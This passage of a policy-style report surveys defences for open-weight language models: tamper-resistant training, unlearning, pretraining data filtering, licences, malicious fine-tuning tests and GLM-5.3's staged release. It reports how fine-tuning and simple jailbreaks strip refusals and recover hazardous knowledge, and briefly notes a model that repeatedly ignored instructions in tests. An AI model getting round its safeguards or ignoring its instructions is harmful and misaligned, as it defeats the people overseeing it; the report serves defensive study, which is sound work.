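On these tests, TAR kept the model's score on hazardous knowledge close to the level of guessing, but lowered its scores in other subjects by about 11 percentage points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Most released chat models rely on refusals, so the more impressive results in the table are weak evidence of how well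 those models would resist tampering.

### Why claims of thousands of steps shrank to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the current version claims "hundreds". Between the two versions, Qi and colleagues at Princeton and Google repeated the tests on TAR and on another defence, RepNoise.

RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful text into noise. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the developers' own model, code and data, but varied the order of the training examples and ran each attack five times. In some settings, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. They tested three attacks on TAR the same way, and the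 most successful run of each raised the model's score on the biosecurity quiz above 60%. The original TAR paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third reached only about 45%.

A software fault explained part of the difference for TAR. The program that shuffled the training examples ignored the researchers' chosen random seeds, so the test attacks presented the examples only in orders that had already been used to train the model to resist. After correcting the fault, Tamirisa and colleagues found that the protection held consistently for 500 steps but became unreliable by 1,000.

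Other details of the tests mattered just as much. Attacks worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues used standard training software instead of the developers' own, or changed a few settings slightly. The original TAR paper had already reported that a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power largely broke the safeguard, but it did not emphasise this in its security claims.

Changing only the format of a test can reveal knowledge that a model seemed to lack. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity quiz in the standard format, roughly what guessing would give. When Qi and colleagues presented the same questions as a chat and read the full answers, it scored above 45%. The developers found that biology texts had contaminated their harmless training data, and they released a corrected model without this weakness. But the new model often wrote nonsense in reply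 to questions such as "What is microbiology?". It scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the model without TAR. It also complied more often with requests involving other kinds of harm, at a rate of 18.8% in one test set, up from 4.3%.

Evaluations easily mislead because a defence has to withstand every attack, while a test covers only a few. An attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so an average over several runs understates the danger. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) proposes a newer defence called BECON and compares it with RepNoise. In one test, a single run gave RepNoise a harmfulness score of 9.6 and BECON 34.3, where lower is safer. In two further runs, RepNoise scored 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON stayed near 33. Their averages are almost equal, but an attacker who made all three attempts would reach 46.2 against RepNoise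 and 34.3 against BECON.

Qi and colleagues suggest limiting claims about resistance to fine-tuning the way makers of safes limit theirs. A safe with a TL-15 rating withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A statement that a model "resists fine-tuning" is almost meaningless unless it names the methods, the effort and the number of attempts. Casper and colleagues reviewed the wider field and found the same pattern as with TAR. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples or steps, but the best defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders test them.

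### Other defences and attempts at unlearning

Other defences also work on the model's internal activity. One family, called circuit breakers, redirects the activity that harmful requests produce so that it no longer leads to a useful answer. Another trains the model to behave safely even while someone disturbs its internal numbers. TamperBench's five defended models included examples of both, and neither gave lasting protection.

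Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the defences made the Llama models much less useful to honest users, cutting their MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet the average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

RepNoise's developers had seen signs of this fragility. In an appendix, *Representation Noising* (2024) describes a stronger attack that defeats the method and reports that results depend heavily on the random seed. The defence withstood longer training with one seed but failed much sooner with another. Because of this variation, the developers left averages over several seeds out of the main paper.

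Unlearning methods are more ambitious because they try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. If they succeeded, it would matter less whether anyone removed the refusals. In practice, the knowledge usually comes back too quickly for the model to have learned it again from scratch, which suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge without erasing it.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model to show how this can happen. The model is a single number that starts at zero. One hazardous example, whose answer is either +1 or −1, moves the number a fixed fraction of the way towards that answer, and each later harmless example moves it the same fraction of the way back towards zero. If the fraction is a tenth, the number after 20 harmless examples is ±0.1 × 0.9²⁰, or about ±0.012.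 The model's output is then almost the same as that of a model that never saw the example, but the number's sign still fully reveals the answer. Real models are far more complicated, but training can also suppress behaviour in them while leaving the underlying information in place.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared ten earlier defences, many of them unlearning methods, on a Llama model with 8 billion weights. It measured how many steps of fine-tuning the model needed under each defence to score above 60% on the biosecurity quiz. All ten defences eventually failed. In its worst setting, TAR lasted about 66 steps, compared with 10 for the undefended model, so even "several hundred" may be too high when an attacker tries a range of settings.

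Some researchers have suggested training models on false information about dangerous procedures instead of trying to remove the accurate information. Casper and colleagues note that the effect doesn't carry over reliably to new situations and can disrupt the model's knowledge of related subjects. A public institution would have another reason to hesitate, since it would be publishing a model it had deliberately trained to give false information.

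### What theory says about slowing an attacker down

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also asked whether any defence of this kind could give a guarantee. They start from a standard result about how fast training can go. For an idealised smooth problem, the best method of its type reaches an acceptable error after a number of steps for which the guarantee is

steps ≥ √(2L · d² / ε) − 1

Here d is the distance between the starting weights and the weights the attacker wants, ε is the error the attacker will accept, and L describes how sharply the slope of the loss can change. Where the slope changes sharply, training has to take small steps to avoid overshooting. A defender can't do much about d, because a fine-tuned model usually lies close to the original. But L has no upper limit, and making it four times as large roughly doubles the number of steps the attacker needs.

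Their own defence, SpecDef, raises L by inflating certain values in the weights and adding layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers. Trying to retrain the model then damages it. In their tests, strong enough versions of SpecDef prevented fine-tuning of models with 8 and 20 billion weights, with almost no loss of ordinary ability.

They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If the defender inflates a value to M, a model k times as large lets the attacker reduce it to M^(1/k). A value of one million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size, and to 100 in one three times the size. The defender can multiply M with almost no effort, but each increase adds only a little to the attacker's work. The proof covers any defence that slows training in this way, which the paper describes as a broad class. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues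 still see a use for such defences in preventing accidental misuse, where nobody is trying to get round them.

The October paper by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues shows that even complete unlearning, which would leave an attacker nothing to recover, can't guarantee protection. Two models can give identical answers and contain equally little information about a subject, yet learn it at very different speeds. In an extreme case constructed in the paper, a model contains no information about the hazardous answers and still learns them in a single step. Removing information may slow an attacker in a particular model, but the developer can't infer from the removal alone that it will. The authors extend this argument to models whose developers filtered the hazardous texts out of the training data.

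An attacker also doesn't always need to retrain the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity using far fewer resources, so a defence against fine-tuning addresses only part of the problem.

### Whether raising the cost helps

Given these results, the realistic aim is to make safeguards expensive to remove. Tamirisa and colleagues say that tamper resistance raises an adversary's initial costs but that people can eventually get round it. Casper and colleagues think that practical methods can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". They estimate that, at present, even a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps might take only minutes and tens of dollars to retrain, although collecting suitable training data may be harder. The cost of removing safeguards also has an upper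 limit, because no one would pay more to remove them than to train an equally capable model without them.

Making refusals more expensive to remove would deter many people if each of them had to pay. Suppose 1,000 people want a version of a model without refusals, and removal costs $50. A defence that raised the cost to $5,000 might put off nearly all of them. But if one person pays and publishes the result, the other 999 need only download it. The protection therefore lasts only until the most capable and motivated person in the group shares a copy. This already happens on a large scale. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

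The objection is strongest for general refusals, because one altered copy suits almost everyone who wants them removed. It is weaker for someone who needs the model to learn a specialised and dangerous task, since a published copy without refusals may not have that skill. This person would then have to train the model further, and a defence that makes training difficult could hinder them.

Making safeguards harder to remove can also delay the first altered copy. For a popular model the delay will probably be short, because many people are trying. Fewer people may bother with a less capable public model such as Apertus, but there is also less to gain from removing its safeguards, so a delay would be less valuable.

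Websites that host models can slow the spread of a copy by taking it down. Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle to identify models that break their rules, but are hopeful about methods that trace an altered model back to its original. These methods could help a platform find copies on its own site, but not the ones people have already saved.

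## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Training a model on ten examples can be enough to undo a refusal, because the model already has the knowledge needed to answer, but ten examples are too few to teach it virology. If the developer kept the relevant texts out of the training data, anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must collect the texts and do the training themselves.

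Data filtering differs from unlearning in this respect. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models could still learn a forbidden subject from new examples after unlearning had suppressed their answers about it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues showed that filtering offers no guarantee either, so researchers have to measure how much it slows an attacker down.

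### How a filter works

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public test. Its authors work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to remove knowledge that could help with biological weapons from a collection of hundreds of millions of web documents, and designed a pipeline with a cheap check first and a more careful one after it:

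1. A language model extracts key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. A simple program then searches every training document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the web collection, go straight into the training set.
2. A classifier reads the rest, because a word like "pathogen" also appears in articles on kitchen hygiene. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, including hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. It gives each document a probability of being hazardous.
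3. The program removes documents that score above a threshold and returns the others to the training set.
4. The developer makes up for the missing text, so that the model gets as much training as it would have had without the filter, and trains it from scratch.

Running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, which any public institution able to train a model could afford.

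The results below come mainly from filtering with a crude word list, not the classifier, and that list discarded a good deal of ordinary biology. The "strong" filter used only the list, removing every document with enough suspicious words, about one in 12. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training and added the classifier only in the final phase, where the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

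### What "Deep Ignorance" found

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They trained one of the models on the unfiltered data for comparison.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the quiz from the TAR tests. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, almost twice as much as guessing, so they dropped the questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but models with circuit breakers scored even lower. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading showed no overall loss outside biology.

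The models differed more under attack. The researchers fine-tuned each one on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as those with defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, while the circuit breakers quickly stopped working. This second result may be more useful to a hospital that adapts a model to its own letters, since harmless fine-tuning doesn't accidentally supply the knowledge the model lacks.

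Ten thousand steps is still a modest effort. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 to rent at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the greater obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made collection, and WMDP's developers estimate that its datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

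To go beyond filtering, the team also trained models on false information about hazardous biology. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' quiz scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since become more cautious. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien worries that the paper "painted a too rosy picture" and calls filtering insufficient for models that anyone can download.

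### Anthropic's test and the studies of 2026

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out texts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, they report the share of above-chance knowledge that survived:

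(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter reduced the model's dangerous knowledge by a third, with no significant loss in general knowledge, science, code or prose. However, the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and the team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the dangerous knowledge.

The classifier that did best in preliminary tests needed too much computing power to run on all the data, so the team tried it as a second check after a smaller one. That combination slightly increased the model's hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues think the preliminary tests were misleading because they used AI-written documents, which differ from real web pages. A developer can't be sure that a filter works until it has trained a model on the filtered data.

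Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that serves both ordinary customers and vetted biologists would like two models with different abilities. Anthropic's researchers have also shown that training can confine hazardous knowledge to a part of the weights that the developer can remove. In principle, a public body could use this method to publish the model without that knowledge and keep the complete one for approved laboratories.

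The language-model studies from 2026 used smaller models than "Deep Ignorance" did and used medicine as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. They mainly compare ways of filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. A model can learn from fragments, as an early OpenAI model did when it picked up some French from scattered phrases in English web pages. Removing only words and phrases also keeps the harmless rest of each page.

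With word-level filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They kept their general knowledge but did slightly worse in biology.

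Removing knowledge from a model can cause new problems. One filtered model, when asked about dry lips, named cancer as a possible cause. A model should decline to answer questions on a subject it knows nothing about, but Rathi and Radford found that whether it does so depends on how the training data was filtered. After the same refusal training, the model trained on data with medical words removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

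Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add a second step. The two EPFL researchers first removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(kept text)
suppression: θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L(removed text)

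θ is the model's weights, L is its error in predicting a text, and ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest. η is the step size, and c, usually 5, makes the suppression steps larger. Ordinary steps improve the model's predictions of the retained text, while suppression steps worsen its predictions of medical text.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles an attacker had to train the filtered model on before it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

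| Model size (weights) | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model about 20 times as expensive to retrain as document filtering did, with little damage to general ability. But an attacker needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to undo ordinary filtering, whereas the models in "Deep Ignorance" resisted 305 million tokens.

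The two figures measure different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles, which may improve as soon as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about hazardous biology, which requires specific facts. Their models were also much larger and had far more training. Even so, the gap between the figures is too wide to treat 300 million tokens as the general strength of data filtering.

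Some developers of specialised biology models already leave dangerous material out of their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and those of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. The paper treats it as an open question whether the findings from language models hold for these biology models.

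### Why filtering made little difference to gpt-oss

The least encouraging evidence comes from gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model. OpenAI filtered its training data with the weapons filters it had built for GPT-4o, and cut several biology-related datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, after training both models to stop refusing. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

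The simplest explanation is that web collections repeat the same facts many times, so a model that reads trillions of tokens can probably learn them from the half that remains. The comparison also mainly tests the halving, since Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data went through the same weapons filters. If it did, the result is not evidence about those filters.

Wallace and colleagues also suggest that if halving the biology data weakened gpt-oss so little, an attacker may gain little by training it on more of that data. This is reassuring only about how much further the model could improve, because the same result implies that it already had most of the ability the cut was supposed to remove.

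Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how a developer carries it out, and complain that companies rarely publish how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. Casper and O'Brien also led "Deep Ignorance", so they have some stake in this explanation. They also note that large models can infer things from related information, and that nobody knows whether more capable models need much more extensive filtering as a result. If they do, that would be worse for filtering in general. No published test has thoroughly removed a subject from a model the size of gpt-oss, so both explanations remain open. A developer's statement that it "filtered" its data is therefore poor evidence of what the model can't do.

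### Toxicity and computer security

Filtering works much better on knowledge than on attitudes. A model needs precise facts, found in a small share of documents, to help with a virus, but it needs no special facts to insult someone. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes models whose training data had harmful web text removed, with some of that text rewritten to keep the useful information and explain the harm. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from this project, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

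Some models trained on less toxic text even become easier to trick. The researchers who found this suggest that a model has to know what abuse looks like to avoid it. Rathi and Radford suggest that medicine is different because a filtered model only has to notice words it has hardly ever seen to refuse medical questions. Insults consist mostly of ordinary words, so the model has to learn from examples how to judge the way someone is using them.

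Filtering therefore suits misuse safeguards better than it suits the other purposes of commercial restraints. It can make a model worse at sexual fiction, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the team removed sexual content and personal data first and left filters for specific harms for later. Filtering can't make a model honest or politically balanced. Chen and colleagues suggest leaving out papers that describe how an AI could deceive or sabotage its developers, which might at least keep a model from learning the methods, but they have not tried it.

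For filtering to work, the subject also has to be broad enough and separate enough from useful knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on whole fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. But removing a whole field takes more useful knowledge away from honest users. Virology is a small specialism that most users of a general assistant don't need, but a public health institute does need it.

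Dangerous knowledge is even harder to filter out in computer security. To prevent a buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it, a programmer needs to understand how an attacker would exploit one. Lessons, bug reports and software patches explain this, and they also teach programming. Removing enough of this material to leave a model unable to attack software would probably also leave it unable to secure software.

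### When a search tool supplies the missing text

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that were easy for a non-expert to answer with the abstract and hard without it. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstracts. Adding circuit breakers largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

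The open-book test shows only that a model can find an answer in an abstract it is given, which is reading comprehension. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, someone who can supply the right abstract could read it too. This objection weakens as models get better at searching on their own, because the model can then find the papers, compare them and explain them to a person who would not have known where to look. Background knowledge probably still matters for that work, but the open-book test doesn't measure it.

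The weakness can even be useful for a hosted service. The operator controls the search tool, so it could use the same filtered model for everyone but give only vetted scientists access to a database of sensitive papers. People who download the model, however, can connect it to any sources they like.

### Checking the filter in public

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks the choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. The institute helped write "Deep Ignorance", so its endorsement is not independent. The report also notes that companies have disclosed little about how they filter training data or how well the filtering works.

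A fully open public project could do better because it publishes its training data. Outsiders could search the data for hazardous texts that the filter missed, and look for useful texts that it wrongly removed, such as vaccination advice or reports on past epidemics. Speakers of smaller languages could check whether a word list designed for English had missed dangerous material in their own. Casper and colleagues name the web's many languages as one of the main difficulties in filtering at scale, and a public model often has to serve several of them.

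The same openness can help an attacker, who could use the documents a filter removed to train the missing knowledge back into a model. Those documents are already sorted, and getting good data may otherwise be the most expensive part of an attack. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

Withholding the removed documents protects less when the source is public. If a project starts from a well-known web collection and publishes everything it kept, anyone can compare the two and find what is missing. The missing texts would also include spam, duplicates and texts removed for copyright reasons, so an attacker would have to sort them, but a published classifier would make that easy. To avoid this, a project could publish the data it kept and the filter's measured error rates, and show the classifier and the rejected documents only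 to approved reviewers. The project would then not be fully open, and with a method like DETER, which uses the removed texts in training, outsiders could not reproduce the model at all.

The risk of publishing what a filter removes depends on how precise the filter is. The strong filter in "Deep Ignorance" rejected one document in 12. Most of these were probably ordinary biology, so publishing them would tell an attacker little. A short list of the documents that a good classifier ranks as most dangerous would be far more useful to someone without the training to recognise them. An expert could find those documents on the public web anyway, but it makes sense to keep the list private.

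Filtering has to happen before training. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor filter's faults may become clear only at the end of a long training run, when fixing them means training again, and a public institution may have the budget for only one attempt. Testing the filter first on a small model, like those in the 2026 studies, would be a sensible precaution. A ministry that adopts a company's open-weight model instead gets whatever filtering the company did. It can't filter the data afterwards, and in the case of gpt-oss it couldn't find out exactly what OpenAI had removed.

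## Licences, staged access and the decision to release weights

Once a developer has trained a model, it can restrain the model only by attaching conditions to the weights, opening access in stages, or keeping the weights to itself. After publishing the weights, the developer cannot recall the files or see what people do with them.

### What a licence can restrain

A licence permits people to copy, change and share a model, and can attach conditions to that permission. If someone breaks the conditions, the developer can demand that they stop, and can sue. But the developer first has to learn of the breach, identify the person and find a court whose orders that person has to obey.

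Permissive licences set few conditions. Apertus uses Apache 2.0, which requires people to keep the legal notices with any copy they pass on but contains no list of prohibited uses, so someone who fine-tuned Apertus to write insults would not breach the licence.

Other licences prohibit particular uses. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) describes Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) as a response to the potential misuse of AI. The OpenRAIL versions let anyone use, alter and share the model, provided they respect a list of restrictions and pass the same list on with any altered copy. Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited certain uses, including military ones.

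The best-known alleged breach is the use of Llama models for Chinese military purposes despite the licence's ban on military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites these allegations and concludes that such terms are often hard to enforce. An American company has little hope of enforcing a licence against a foreign army in court. According to Tse and colleagues, use restrictions also do not reliably survive when people alter a model and upload the new version, despite the duty to pass them on.

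Licences work better on organisations that have something to lose. A hospital's lawyers will read the terms, and a hosting company with paying customers won't want to be caught breaking them. A licence could in principle impose any restraint, including a ban on love scenes, but the developer would never know what a private user wrote at home.

Recent licence changes have had more to do with money than with preventing harm. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have switched to Apache 2.0, while China's leading developers have adopted more restrictive licences.

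| Licence | Example | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Apertus | No prohibited uses listed |
| MIT | GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.AI | No prohibited uses listed |
| Llama licence | Meta's Llama models | Prohibits certain uses, including military ones |
| OpenRAIL | The image generator Stable Diffusion | Prohibits listed uses, in altered copies too |
| Devstral 2 licence | A coding model from the French company Mistral | Grants no rights to companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
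| Kimi K3 licence | A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | Hosting companies with over $20 million in revenue in 12 months need a separate agreement |
| GLM-5.3 licence | Z.AI's flagship model | Hosting companies with over $10 billion in revenue in 12 months must pass a Z.AI security review before commercial use |

The Devstral and Kimi clauses, which Willison (2026) quotes, depend on a company's revenue. A fraudster working alone would satisfy both.

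GLM-5.3's licence clause is unusual because it mentions security. noze's *GLM-5.3* explains that the clause covers businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model with real control over it. It exempts finished products with the model built in and services that only relay requests to another host. In practice, it applies to a few giant cloud companies. They serve many people, so a review under the clause could do some good if it made them add filters. However, Z.AI decides what the review involves, and the clause gives Z.AI influence over some of its largest potential competitors.

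### Testing the most harmful version first

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals cheaply, so before releasing the weights, a developer has to make a harmful version itself, test it privately, and decide whether it would accept everyone having that version.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in two fields, a method Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. For computer security, it practised "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. This training gave a better idea of what a determined group could teach the model than removing its refusals alone, which would have shown only what it already knew.

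OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions that the company wanted to answer:

1. Could an attacker train the model to "High" capability, a danger level in OpenAI's own safety rules, in biology and chemistry or in computer security? The altered copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below that level. An internal safety group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought gpt-oss-120b to High.
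2. Would the release significantly advance what open models could do in biology? On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to open models' abilities in biology, without moving them forward substantially.

OpenAI then published the original weights and kept the altered copies private.

Only the first question has a fixed limit. The answer to the second depends on what other developers have published, so it becomes more favourable each time one of them releases a stronger model. If ten developers in turn each publish a model 5% more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the starting model. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend.

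OpenAI was also testing its own product, and its researchers could try only some of the possible attacks. Published weights stay available while training methods improve, so a later attacker may be able to do more with them. Still, the researchers had some of the best training tools in the industry, and a university would find it hard to test its own model as thoroughly.

### How the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework sets its limits

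The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 turns worst-case testing into a procedure for deciding on a release. It applies to open-weight models near the leading edge of ability in dangerous fields. The developer considers four things, which the framework calls dimensions:

- The deployment environment is where the model runs and what controls surround it.
- Threat sources are the people, errors and faults that could turn the model to harm.
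- Enabling capability is what the model can do towards a specific kind of harm once nobody restrains it.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand that harm and recover, for example by fixing software flaws quickly.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that capacity. This is an overall judgement, and the framework provides no formula for it.

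In a hypothetical example, a public university builds a coding model and tests it on 100 hacking tasks. With its safeguards on, the model completes 10. After the university's researchers fine-tune a copy for hacking, the copy completes 40.

| Dimension | If the university hosts the model | If it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | One service, with filters and records | Any computer, with or without filters |
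| Threat source | Account holders, whom the university can ban | Anyone, from casual users to well-funded teams, plus people who weaken the model by accident |
| Enabling capability | 10 tasks | 40 tasks |
| Societal resilience | Many organisations have not yet fixed known flaws | The same, although defenders can also use the weights |

Suppose the university judges that society can currently cope with a model that gives its users 25 of these tasks. The hosted service is below that limit, but the published weights would be above it. If the university looked only at the unaltered model's score of 10, it would have to treat that score as too high for an open release but acceptable for a hosted one. This is the main reason for setting lower capability thresholds for open weights. On a company's servers, filters and account checks reduce some of the danger. A published model is available to every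 kind of user at once, and its developer can't exclude anyone.

If the university compares the altered copy's 40 tasks with the limit, it has already allowed for people removing the safeguards, so it would be a mistake to count that danger again by lowering the limit because refusals are easy to remove. It could still reasonably choose a lower limit for published weights, say 20, because it won't be able to monitor or withdraw them.

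The framework then sorts models into zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for altered versions, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release or access for approved researchers. In the red zone, the model has crossed a "red line", which an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab defined as an unacceptable outcome. Release then stops until the model is evaluated again.

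The university's model would be yellow. The university could give software maintainers and water utilities access to the model for a few months while they repair the flaws it finds. If the repairs raised the number of tasks society could absorb from 25 to 45, the university could move the model to green without changing its weights. Otherwise, it could keep hosting the model.

Tse and colleagues accept that developers with different tolerances for risk will reach different conclusions about the same model. The framework is therefore useful to a developer that wants to be careful, but it would do little to stop one that is determined to publish.

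### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI helped write this framework, which uses one of the company's own releases as its practical example. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, it gave access to selected security partners.

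eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that Z.AI also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source software projects. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.AI, and the framework's acknowledgements thank Wagner, so this is a friendly witness.

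The weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on 25 August according to noze, or on 28 August according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.AI writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. Within the longer time limit, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, completed 39 and Claude Fable 5 completed 247, although noze notes that Z.AI did not list Fable among the models it tested itself.

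GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried to train similar abilities into it. An ideal worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would therefore have predicted roughly what GLM-5.3 can do. If Z.AI's own engineers did not expect the result, other developers may also underestimate how much capability an attacker could add to the models they publish.

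Evaluations after the release were less favourable than the framework's account. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and they were comparing a downloadable model with ones that have a company's protections around them. But others shared their concern about the model's abilities. They cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks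 at least once. This was the firm's strongest result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

Cornelißen thinks outsiders can't judge what the two-week delay achieved. It probably gave some maintainers time to make repairs, but two weeks is little time to fix 2,436 flaws, even if many had already been fixed. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restriction with the lasting approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

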